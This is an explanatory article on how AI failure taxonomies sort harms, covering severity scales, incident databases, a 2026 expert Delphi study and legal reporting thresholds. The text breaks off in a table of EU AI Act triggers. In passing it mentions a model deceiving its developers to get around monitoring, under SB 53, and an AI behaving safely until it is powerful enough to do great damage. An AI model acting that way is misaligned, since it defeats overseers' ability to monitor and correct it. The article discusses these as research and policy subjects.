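# Should AI failure taxonomies be ordered by severity, intent, or tractability of prevention?

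## What is an AI failure taxonomy, and what can it be ordered by?

An AI failure taxonomy is a set of categories for sorting the harms that AI systems cause or could cause, with rules for deciding where each case goes. Academics, think tanks, companies, volunteer groups and intergovernmental bodies have published dozens of them, nearly all since 2020. The people who run public databases of AI accidents use taxonomies to label cases and find similar ones. Developers can use them as checklists before a release, and regulators need some version of one to decide which events a company must report.

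AI failure taxonomies differ in what they sort by. Some start with the kind of harm, some with whether anyone intended it, and some with what went wrong inside the system or the organisation around it. They could also sort by how severe the harm is or how easily someone could have prevented it. The choice affects which cases people compare and count together, and they may miss similarities between cases in different categories.

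### Failure, incident, near miss and risk

*AI failure*, in the broad sense, means any event or behaviour in which an AI system, or someone's use of one, causes or could cause harm. Examples include a car's vision system missing a pedestrian and a fraudster cloning a voice with software that works as its makers promised, though an engineer might fairly object that nothing failed in the second case. Many published schemes list both kinds of case, so anyone comparing the schemes needs one term that covers both.

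An *AI incident* is a recorded event in which an AI system played some part in a harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares current definitions and shows that they differ on whether the harm must have happened. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of reports that opened in November 2020, includes near harms as well as harms. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts only events that led to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" in much the same way. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable models, goes further. It requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, if this materially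 raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody has been harmed.

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) defines the term more narrowly. Hoffmann and Frase, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, built their framework after labelling about 100 real incidents. In a "harm event", harm definitely occurred. In a "harm issue", harm did not occur but had a reasonable probability of doing so, and a near miss is a harm issue in which the danger was imminent. For example, a self-driving car that stops a hand's breadth from a cyclist would be a near miss, while a flaw in its braking software that has not yet put anyone in danger would be only a harm issue.

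These distinctions affect incident counts. The AI Incident Database and the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC) both show a steep rise in cases, but Hoffmann and Frase point out that the two databases' totals differ substantially, probably because they define and collect incidents differently. The AI Incident Database held more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025, but Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, warns that a single entry may cover several separate harms that a journalist combined in one story. It is still an open question whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many.

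*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adopts the Society for Risk Analysis's definition and treats an AI *risk* as the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence associated with developing or deploying AI. A full description of a risk states how likely the occurrence is and how bad it would be. An incident has already happened, so its likelihood no longer needs stating, and its severity can in principle be looked up. However, curators now label past incidents with categories that other researchers wrote for possible future harms, and Sidhu and colleagues list the resulting mismatch among the field's unsolved problems.

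Textbooks advise that a taxonomy's categories should cover every case without overlapping, but covering every case doesn't by itself make a taxonomy useful. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of risks to whole societies, illustrates this with the example of sorting AI risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number, which leaves no gaps but is useless. It instead judges a taxonomy by whether it reveals new risks or recommends helpful interventions. This suggests that a good way to describe failures may differ from a good way to act on them.

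### Dividing, ranking and deciding what to do first

"Ordering" can mean dividing entries into categories without ranking them. It can also mean ranking the categories, from worst to mildest or from most common to rarest. Or it can mean deciding what to work on first, which depends on the ranking, the cost of a remedy, what other people are already doing and who is making the decision.

A taxonomy can divide failures into categories without ordering them, as an early scheme shows. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Yampolskiy (2015) drew a grid of eight cells. It classifies dangerous systems by whether they became dangerous before or after deployment, and by whether this happened on purpose, by mistake, through the environment (such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory), or independently, through changes the system made to itself. As *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and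 some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) points out, the grid is meant to cover every path to a dangerous system, regardless of how likely the path is or how severe the damage would be.

Yampolskiy ranks the dangers separately, in the argument around the grid. He calls AI that is deliberately made malevolent the most dangerous type and the hardest to defend against, because a malicious designer can also build in every other kind of fault. He also calls it the most important problem in AI safety. Yet he thinks little could be done about it once AI is widespread, and very little before the law treats making such systems as a crime. A funder who accepted all this would know which row of the grid was worst but still not know where to put the money, because being both the worst danger and the hardest to prevent could be a reason to start with that row or with almost any other.

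### One failure, sorted four ways

An invented case helps to distinguish the properties by which people sort AI failures. Suppose a clinic uses an AI system to turn doctors' handwritten notes into prescriptions. The system reads "0.5 mg" as "5 mg". A pharmacist who is used to the system being right approves the prescription without looking at the note. The patient takes ten times the intended dose, spends two nights in hospital and recovers.

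*Severity* is how much harm a failure did, or would do if it happened, regardless of how likely it was. Here one person suffered a temporary injury, so the case ranks with a delivery robot that knocks someone over and breaks their ankle. With a different drug, the same misreading might have killed the person, so whoever grades severity has to choose whether to count only the harm that happened or also the harm that could have happened.

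*Intent* is whether a particular actor aimed at the result or expected it. The developer, the clinic and the pharmacist did neither. Sorting by intent groups the overdose with a hiring program that marks down women although nobody wanted it to. If the patient had erased the decimal point to get more of the drug, the user's intent would be different but the developer's would be the same, so an entry for intent is of little use unless it specifies the actor.

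*Causal mechanism* is the technical or organisational process that produced the failure. The overdose has at least two mechanisms, a model that misses small marks on paper and a human check that no longer worked. The misreading groups the overdose with a case in which a postal machine misreads a house number and sends a parcel to the wrong door. The harm from the misdelivery is trivial, but an engineer would learn something from seeing the two cases together.

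*Tractability* is how much a given amount of effort or money would reduce a failure's likelihood or harm. If nobody should ever take more than 1 mg of this drug, a rule in the pharmacy's software that blocks larger doses might take a few days to add and would have stopped the overdose. Training the model to read every doctor's handwriting might take years. Tractability therefore depends on the remedy as well as the failure. The same rule would also block a forged prescription for 5 mg, so ordering failures by tractability would put the accident next to the crime.

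Each way of sorting failures requires different evidence. Hospital records are mostly enough to judge severity. Judging intent requires knowing what people foresaw, and finding the mechanism requires investigating the system and the workplace. Estimating tractability requires predicting what would happen if someone put effort into prevention.

### Facets and single lists

A database can use all four by storing each as a *facet*, a property that curators record separately so that users can sort the same entries by any of them. Online shops do this with separate filters for size and price. The overdose would be one row, with separate columns for severity, intent, and the other two.

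The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* shows three schemes: CSET's, which characterises harms; the MIT AI Risk Repository's; and Goals, Methods and Failures. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes the last scheme, which consists of three linked lists. An annotator first records the system's goal, such as translation or face recognition, which is nearly always public. The annotator then records the methods behind the system, and finally the likely technical causes of the failure, using earlier incidents with similar goals and methods as a guide. Each label also has a confidence level, "known" or "potential".

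In their first batch of 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time, annotators attached an average of 3.78 technical causes to each incident. Facets can record all of these causes, whereas a single list with room for only one would have lost most of them or forced the annotators to choose with little evidence. Just over half of the labels were uncertain, marked only as "potential".

The AI Incident Database hosts several rival taxonomies, and Sidhu and colleagues give a good reason for not seeing this as a problem. When two jurisdictions define "incident" differently, a company faces two sets of legal duties that eventually have to be reconciled. Two taxonomies, however, can simply serve different purposes, such as helping an engineer find similar faults and helping a policy analyst count kinds of harm. The drawback is that people have to fill in every facet, and according to Sidhu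 and colleagues, nobody has yet applied any of the hosted taxonomies to the whole database. A user who filters by cause therefore searches only the incidents that have been labelled.

A faceted database lets its users choose how to sort failures, but someone has to choose an order before acting on them. A printed list must put one failure first, and a budget is stricter still, because money spent on one problem cannot go to another. If a funder sorts the same hundred failures once by severity and once by tractability, the two lists will differ, and the funder must pick one or combine them with weights, which also sets an order.

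A decision tree falls between the two. Critch and Russell borrowed theirs from fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers work down from an unwanted outcome through questions that together cover every possibility. The first question is whether a unified group, such as a company, a military or a social movement, is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If not, they classify the harm as "diffusion of responsibility" and ask nothing further. Their example is the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. If there is such a group, the user then asks whether it expected a major impact on society, whether it expected harm, whether it intended harm, and whether it acted for a state.

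In the tree, questions about expectation come only after a "yes" to the question about a unified group. If several of the trading firms had foreseen a crash and carried on regardless, the tree would have nowhere to record their foresight. If accountability and intent were separate facets, a user could find exactly those cases. The tree's advantages are that it leads to one answer and draws attention to harms that no single actor produced, which Critch and Russell thought earlier work had neglected. They criticise Yampolskiy's grid for presuming that a system's creators share one intention.

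### What the published schemes ask first

In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) sorted the risks of language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, into six areas. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) wrote *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* for the general public, working with more than 25 volunteers and drawing on the roughly 1,500 cases then in the AIAAIC repository. They complained that earlier schemes reflected their creators' goals and biases and mostly served practitioners and governments.

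| Scheme | Authors | Date and standing | What it sorts | First dividing question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathways to dangerous AI | Yampolskiy | 2015, history | Ways a system could become dangerous | When did it become dangerous, and how? (a grid, both at once) |
| Language-model risks | Weidinger and colleagues | 2021, history | Risks | Which of six areas of risk? |
| Goals, Methods and Failures | Pittaras and McGregor | 2022, older but still in use | Incidents | What was the system for? |
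| TASRA | Critch and Russell | 2023, history | Risks to whole societies | Is a unified group accountable for creating it? |
| CSET AI Harm Framework | Hoffmann and Frase | 2023, older but still in use | Incidents | Is the harm tangible or intangible? |
| AIAAIC harm taxonomy | Abercrombie and colleagues | 2024, older | Incidents | Which of nine kinds of harm? |
| Mechanisms of AI harm | Hoffmann | 2025, recent | Incidents | Was the harm intentional? |
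| MIT AI Risk Repository | Slattery and colleagues | 2026, current | Risks from other frameworks | By cause: which entity, with what intent, and when? By domain: which of seven? |

The schemes marked as history matter now mainly for what later researchers took from them. Most of the rest fall into the two families that Sidhu and colleagues describe, those that classify why something happened and those that classify what harm it did. These families can overlap within a single scheme. Slattery and colleagues list the six areas of the 2022 version of the language-model scheme as discrimination, hate speech and exclusion; information hazards; misinformation harms; malicious uses; human-computer interaction harms; and environmental and socioeconomic harms. "Malicious uses" describes a purpose, while most of the other areas describe an effect, so a deliberate lie that spreads widely could be classified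 under either malicious uses or misinformation harms.

A scheme's first question also reflects what its makers wanted from it. Hoffmann and Frase put tangible harm first because outsiders can observe and verify it, so different annotators are more likely to agree. A broken arm, for example, is much easier to establish afterwards than a child's distress at a violent video, over which reasonable people will differ. They chose this order to get good data, and it doesn't imply that intangible harm is less serious. Two years later, Hoffmann wanted to guide prevention, so she separated intentional from unintentional harm because interventions have to reach different people in each case.

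None of the eight schemes divides failures first by severity. Hoffmann and Frase left severity, and how far a harm spreads, to future versions of their framework. However, Abercrombie and colleagues' comparison table lists severity as a dimension of the OECD's work on defining incidents.

None of the eight is ordered by tractability either, in its first question or any later one. Abercrombie and colleagues summarise the distinguishing features of 14 earlier schemes, and ease of prevention is not among them. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) describes several more schemes but mentions none ordered by how much effort a remedy would take. For example, IBM's risk atlas is organised by where a risk originates, such as training data or output, and the AI Vulnerability Database by security, ethics and performance. This evidence covers only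 a few well-known schemes and some one-line descriptions of others. More than 70 general frameworks exist, and one of the rest may well be ordered by tractability.

Some of the eight taxonomies come close to ordering failures by tractability. Critch and Russell chose accountability partly because it bears on what kinds of policy might work, and Hoffmann discusses countermeasures alongside her mechanisms. Neither estimates how much a given effort would reduce a given failure. One plausible reason, as the overdose example showed, is that an annotator with a news report can often identify the harm and sometimes its cause, but the report will rarely contain the cost and effect of a remedy that nobody tried.

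### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Because there are so many taxonomies, the same word can refer to different risks. "Privacy" may refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. Slattery and colleagues built the MIT AI Risk Repository to collect these competing lists. In April 2024 they searched Scopus, a large index of academic papers, and seven preprint servers for frameworks and taxonomies of AI risk. Together with citation searches and experts' suggestions, this produced 17,288 unique records. Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts, using software that learned from their decisions to show them the records most likely to be relevant first. They stopped after 7,945 records, when the last 50 had included nothing relevant. They then read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Over the following 20 months, people recommended another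 122 documents, of which 31 qualified.

That makes 74 frameworks, including 26 preprints and 15 reports. The team recorded each framework's categories and subcategories in their original terms, which gave 1,725 risks. They excluded anything not in English and anything limited to one sector or one type of risk, so a specialist in medical AI, for example, would need other sources.

The team sorted the 1,725 risks using best-fit framework synthesis, in which researchers code material with an existing scheme, change the categories wherever something does not fit, and repeat until the categories no longer need changing. The team wanted a single frame of reference, but the frameworks in their collection were of two kinds. Some described how, when or why a risk arises, while others described specific hazards and harms without their causes. Narrow harms often did not fit in a causal framework, and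 the causal categories were too broad to be very informative by themselves. The team therefore made two classifications and placed each risk in both wherever its description allowed.

The team developed the Causal Taxonomy from Yampolskiy's grid, which it picked because the grid was widely cited, simple and comprehensive. Over three rounds of revision, the team turned the grid's cells into three facets: the entity that causes the risk (human or AI), the intent, and the timing (before or after deployment). Each facet also has an "other" option for mixed or unclear cases. The team developed the Domain Taxonomy from the language-model scheme. The most common risks that did not fit the scheme's six areas concerned the safety and limitations of AI systems themselves, security weaknesses, and competition or failed governance. The team expanded the scheme to include them, which resulted in seven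 domains and 24 subdomains. The seven domains are discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations.

Slattery and colleagues could code 1,480 of the risks by cause and 1,506 by domain. In the current version, they class 35% of the risks as intentional, 35% as unintentional and 30% as neither, mostly because the source did not make the intent clear. They count a risk as intentional if the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal, whether or not anyone wished to do harm. They attribute 42% of the risks to AI systems, 38% to humans and the rest to neither alone. Because they code intent separately, they can also combine it with the other factors. The most common combination is a human acting intentionally after deployment (18%),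 followed by an AI system causing harm unintentionally after deployment (14%).

These percentages measure how much attention people who make frameworks give to each risk, not its share of the harm in the world. Each entry is a category in a framework, so a danger that many authors write about supplies many entries, even if it rarely occurs. Coverage is uneven. The average framework includes 8 of the 24 subdomains, and only 7% of frameworks include risks from several AI systems interacting, though that kind of harm had occurred in the 2010 crash, well before most of them were written.

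A single reviewer coded each risk, consulting the team where necessary, and nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would classify new risks the same way. The most important limitation for ordering, which Slattery and colleagues acknowledge, is that they did not record how likely or severe each risk is. Someone using the database can find every intentional, post-deployment risk that involves fraud, but cannot use it to rank those risks by severity.

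## How are AI failures ranked by severity, and how reliable are the rankings?

Ranking failures by severity requires a scale that covers very different kinds of harm. The scale usually lists types of harm, such as injury or financial loss, and divides each into levels. Every level has an *anchor*, a concrete description of what belongs there. Without anchors, two graders might rate the same failure differently, one as "severe" and the other as "moderate".

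### How a severity scale works

In 2021, researchers at CSET wrote an early severity scale for AI incidents, which is still available on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page. Annotators gave each incident one overall grade, from negligible to critical. A moderate incident injures people but kills nobody, or materially affects their property, finances or civil liberties. A severe incident gravely injures or kills a small number of people, or significantly disrupts a region or country. A critical incident kills many people, or seriously disrupts a whole country or the world. Every grade from minor upwards also includes near misses, so a car that almost kills a cyclist gets the same grade as one that does.

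The annotators graded about 100 incidents. They rated 46 negligible, 19 minor, 12 moderate and 6 severe, and marked 16 as unclear. These grades don't quite match the definitions, under which any death should make an incident severe or critical. The annotators recorded deaths in 8 incidents, but based on these totals they rated at most 7 severe or critical, so at least one fatal incident must have a lower grade or none.

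Counting near misses matters because luck often determines how much harm a fault does. Hoffmann and Frase imagine a self-driving car that cannot detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. It may hit a pedestrian (a "harm event" in their framework), narrowly miss one who jumps aside (a "near miss"), or cross an empty junction (a "harm issue"). The fault is the same in all three cases, so an engineer deciding whether to recall the car would treat them alike, but a grader who counts only actual harm would rank the first far above the other two.

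Intangible harm is even harder to grade. In one incident that CSET's annotators reviewed, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call this a nuisance, and others would say the referee or the fans suffered real distress. When Hoffmann and Frase adapted their framework for real incidents, they stopped trying to separate intangible harm that had happened from intangible harm that might, partly because news reports often lacked enough detail.

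Later scales have separate anchors for each type of harm. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, used one based on CSET's harm types. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, drew on both to make a version with ten types and five levels. These are the anchors for three of the types:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
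|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or minor irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
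| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

On this scale the clinic's overdose is minor, since the patient went to hospital but survived. If the patient had died, the failure would have been substantial. The upper levels are much broader. The severe level, for example, would include both the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and a disaster that killed 900,000.

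### Scoring incidents with a language model

Grading every report by hand becomes impractical as the number of incidents grows, so Mylius had a large language model do it. His proof of concept became the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which covers 1,600 incidents according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. The model reads the reports behind each incident and grades the harm, at first on a scale from 0 to 10. In June the AI Incident Tracker (2025) switched to a simpler scale from 1 to 5, with less ambiguous definitions, and regraded every incident.

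The current scale, in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, rates 13 types of harm on five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. Ten of the types come from CSET's work, and the tracker's makers added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

The tracker's charts count incidents by severity level within each type of harm. One incident can cause several types of harm, so adding up the severe grades could count it more than once. "Negligible" also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. A fraud that costs a pensioner her savings is graded negligible for pollution, so a large number of negligible grades doesn't show that most incidents are harmless. In an earlier version of the tracker, incidents with moderate or high grades in several types of harm almost doubled from 2023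 to 2024, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *High Severity Multiple Categories*. But people submit reports voluntarily, so some of the rise may reflect more reporting.

Grading incidents one at a time misses harm that builds up across many events. The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges this and gives the example of AI displacing workers. Pollution is probably another. In an earlier version of the tracker, described in the Initiative's *Harm Severity*, only one incident scored above negligible for direct environmental damage, but data centres' energy use can do a great deal of damage without producing a single event that a journalist would report as an incident.

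The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes its tracker's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to the agreement between two independent experts, which is a modest standard. For its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers separately graded 10 incidents on ten types of harm, producing 100 pairs of grades. Their agreement was 0.31 on quadratic weighted kappa, which researchers conventionally describe as only "fair". This measure squares the distance between two grades, so 1 against 4 counts nine times as much as 2 against 3, and compares the total disagreement with what random pairing of the same grades would produce. A score of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so a score of 0.31 means the reviewers' disagreement was still 69% of the chance level.

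Several language models reached this baseline without any change to their instructions. However, the team compared the models with the answers reviewers agreed on after discussion, but compared the reviewers with each other before discussion. Agreed answers are probably less erratic than one person's first attempt, which would make the models' test a little easier. The pilot was also very small and did not cover the three newer types of harm. The team plans a larger study. Until then, the tracker is useful for finding incidents that may be serious, but a one-level difference between two incidents means little.

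### The 2026 Delphi study

Incident databases cover only harm that has already happened. To compare future risks, Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. This lets them learn from each other without deferring to the most senior expert, and it clears up disagreements caused only by misread questions.

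The team recruited 272 people from 37 countries who had worked on AI risk for at least two years or had made at least three substantial contributions to the field. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Participants assessed 24 risks, the subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, over the five years to 2030. Each expert rated severity only for risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

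For each risk, the experts spread 100 points over the five severity levels based on how likely they thought each level was. If a risk could cause several types of harm, they were to use the highest level, according to instructions published by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study. The experts scored each risk under two scenarios. "Business as usual" assumes that organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. "Pragmatic mitigations" assumes that they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to mitigate the risks.

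MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* calculates mean severity by multiplying each level's number by its share of an expert's points and adding the products. In its example, an expert puts 20 points on the lowest level, 30 on each of the next two, 15 on severe and 5 on catastrophic. The products are 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.25, so the mean is 2.55.

These were the five risks with the highest means under business as usual:

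| Risk | Mean severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
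| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are AI abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI for those purposes. "Competitive dynamics" refers to companies or states releasing unsafe systems because they are racing one another.

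The order of these five risks is not very informative. The top and bottom means differ by 0.05, and an expert could close that gap by moving 5 of the 100 points up one level. Three of the risks have the same mean to two decimal places. Each risk was also rated by a partly different group, with 120 panellists claiming expertise in dangerous capabilities and 68 in competitive dynamics, so a small difference between two means could reflect which experts answered.

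Risks with similar means can also differ widely in the outcomes the experts expected. The experts gave false information a chance of catastrophe nearly 9 percentage points lower than that of dangerous capabilities, but its mean is almost the same because they put more of its points on the middle severity levels. If the risks were ranked by probability of catastrophe, false information would drop out of the top five.

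This happens because the mean treats every step on the scale as equal, while the anchors rise much faster. For example, a risk that is certain to cause substantial harm, with up to 99 casualties, has a mean of 3. So does a risk with an even chance of negligible harm or more than a million deaths, although its expected death toll is at least 500,000. The probabilities of catastrophic harm are therefore more useful to anyone who mainly cares about the number of deaths, even though they are harder to estimate.

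The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. Saeri and colleagues warn that 10% is only a convenient reference point and that small changes to the anchors could move a risk above or below it. The 18 figures also can't be combined into the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the same events could cause several of the catastrophes together.

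The panel also rated users and the wider public as the most vulnerable to nearly every risk, and the companies that supply computing power and data as the least. It assigned most responsibility for dealing with the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Of 14 industries, it considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable. A single severity ranking leaves out these differences, so a hospital, for example, might reasonably rank privacy or overreliance much higher than the panel did overall.

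Experts agreed most about who was extremely vulnerable. Of those ratings, 81% met the study's test for consensus, which included having at least 90% of answers within one point of the median, compared with 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ratings. The study had no such test for severity, where opinions differed most about the chance of catastrophe. The mean severities may therefore combine widely differing views.

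### How the order changes with mitigation

Under pragmatic mitigations, the experts lowered the mean severity of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The chances of catastrophe fell much less evenly. Competitive dynamics dropped from about 17% to 7%, behind at least six other risks. Environmental harm also started at about 17%, according to PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, but fell only to 12%, level with dangerous capabilities and weapons at the top of the list. Power centralisation and inequality followed at 11%. Every risk still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe.

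Some experts' comments help explain the difference. One thought AI companies could quite easily curb their race, for instance by setting up a shared insurer that would police its members, but was less sure about races between countries. Another considered environmental damage a severe problem even before AI, and thought nobody was likely to tackle it in the current political situation.

Saeri and colleagues advise against concluding from these results that competitive dynamics is more tractable than environmental harm. A large fall may mean that the experts think a risk is easier to reduce, but it may also mean that work on it is already under way, or that a higher starting figure had further to fall. The study cannot separate these explanations. The team also kept its description of the mitigation scenario short, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

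Competitive dynamics and environmental harm started with the same risk estimate, but when experts accounted for mitigations, they lowered the first by more than half and the second by less than a third. Differences in starting points therefore can't fully explain why some estimates fell more than others. This is still weak evidence about tractability. Only 34 people rated environmental harm, and nobody specified how much money or effort the mitigations would take, so the results don't show how much risk a given budget would remove. One participant also wondered how much of such shifts came from people's habit of moving their estimates by round numbers like 5 or 10.

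Saeri and colleagues state that they did not ask how tractable each risk was, and that their priorities reflect perceived danger without weighing costs and benefits. The study's public pages are less clear about this. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* presents several comments as expert views on "tractability". The initiative's *Severity Rankings* describes a chart as ranking risks by how much mitigations reduce their severity, so a hurried reader could mistake the chart for a list of the most fixable problems.

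### Problems with the anchors

The scale can compare risks that cause different types of harm only if the anchors at each level are about equally bad, and the anchors for deaths and money are not. The top of "substantial" pairs 99 casualties with a loss of $100 million, or about $1 million per casualty. The top of "severe" pairs a million deaths with $10 billion, or $10,000 per death. At the threshold of "catastrophic", the figure rises again to $100,000. Because the ratio of money to lives is inconsistent, a risk's rating can depend on which kind of harm an expert has in mind.

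Intangible harms make this worse. Saeri and colleagues suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be comparable to 100 million deaths, although the scale puts it at the same level as 1 million. They also suspect that experts can picture the thresholds more easily for attacks than for slow social changes. If so, experts may rate security risks higher for reasons unrelated to their severity.

The financial scale also has a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion has no level. "Catastrophic" originally began at $10 billion, but people testing the survey thought this was too low, and estimates of existing damage from cybercrime already exceeded it. The team raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the top of "severe" at $10 billion. They didn't add a sixth level to cover the gap because it would have made the survey more demanding. One participant asked which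 category to choose for a loss in the gap. Two experts who expect the same loss could give a risk different chances of catastrophe if one rounds up to "catastrophic" and the other rounds down to "severe".

It was also unclear whether to subtract benefits from harms. The same participant pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year lost a year's work, the loss would count as catastrophic, even if society overall were flourishing. Another asked whether to compare harm with what would have happened without AI. Their example was a formula that overestimates some patients' kidney function, so that fewer of them receive transplants and more die waiting. If the alternative is an expensive blood test that these patients could not get anyway, it is hard to say how many of the deaths to blame on the formula.

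### Experts and forecasters

The panellists know a lot about AI risk, but the team did not select them for a record of accurate predictions. Research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy do. Some panellists also nominated themselves, and all rated risks in their own fields, which they may find especially worrying.

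Saeri and colleagues consider the results consistent with those from forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, a margin so wide that it could turn a 20% chance of catastrophe into 2%. They cite a question from the forecasting site Metaculus about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses, so its threshold for deaths is a thousand times lower than the panel's. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for a catastrophe on the scale of 800 million deaths. Neither comparison does much to confirm or refute the panel's figures.

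Different groups of experts rated different risks, so a risk could rank higher because the group rating it was more worried. The order would be unaffected only if the experts had exaggerated every risk by the same factor. The estimates also date from late 2025, and the team acknowledges that they are a snapshot of a fast-changing field.

### Concern and severity

The panel's ranking was rather different when all 272 experts chose the risks that concerned them most. Each could pick up to three of the 24 risks, including ones outside their expertise. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralisation at 23.5%. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 8th by concern but 20th by severity.

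Saeri and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Some risks may be more prominent to people who do not specialise in them, or the experts may care about something that the severity scale leaves out. One comment supports the second explanation, because the expert who wrote it combined severity with a judgement about prevention. The expert chose overreliance over risks that seemed probable but easy to mitigate, such as data leaks, because overreliance develops unnoticed and is hard to reverse.

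The rankings may also depend on which types of harm are on the scale. Overreliance includes emotional dependence on chatbots, but none of the scale's ten types covered psychological harm. The MIT tracker now includes psychological harm, and a panel using the newer list might well have ranked overreliance higher.

### Should the worst failures come first?

The best argument for putting severity first is that nobody can learn to prevent catastrophes by trial and error. If a delivery robot keeps knocking people over, its maker can change the software and check whether injuries fall, but this is not possible with an event that kills a million people. Everyday experience therefore draws attention to common, smaller failures, and somebody has to work on rare disasters before there is any record of them.

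A rare disaster can also outweigh many smaller ones. Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, which advises organisations to multiply the impact of each risk by its likelihood. By that measure, a 5% chance of a million deaths is as bad as 50,000 certain deaths. Some damage may also be permanent. One panellist argued that once dangerous AI capabilities spread, containing them would no longer be feasible.

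However, people can sometimes learn about large failures from small ones. The clinic's overdose did little lasting harm, but investigating it could lead to dose limits that would also stop a fatal misreading. Investigators who looked only at deaths would miss the warning. This is less true of catastrophes that have no milder version. For example, an AI system that behaved safely until it was powerful enough to do enormous damage might give no useful warning.

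Severity estimates are also least reliable for the events that this argument puts first. The panel disagreed most about catastrophic outcomes, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment. Even with mitigations, all 24 risks still had an estimated chance of catastrophe of at least 5%, so a rule that puts potential catastrophes first would not remove any of them from the list.

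Severity rankings also do not show how much harm a budget could prevent. Suppose one programme could prevent half of the 1,000 deaths that a common failure would otherwise cause, while another addresses a 10% chance of a million deaths. The second programme saves as many lives on average if it lowers that chance to 9.95%, so which failure should come first depends on whether it can lower the chance further. The Delphi study provides no way to tell, though other surveys have asked experts about tractability directly. Saeri and colleagues suggest that a catastrophic risk that nobody can mitigate may call for a different response, such as restricting the use of AI or pausing its development, while a moderate risk may be easy to fix.

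## What do rules miss when they apply only above a severity threshold?

A reporting law needs only one severity threshold, above which companies must tell the authorities what happened. Setting that threshold is easier than ranking every failure by severity, but regulators may never hear about the failures below it.

### Where the EU and US states draw the line

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report a "serious incident", in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms. Sidhu and colleagues give the triggers and deadlines:

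| Law | What triggers a report | Must harm have happened? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 days |
| EU AI Act | A death | Yes | 10 days |
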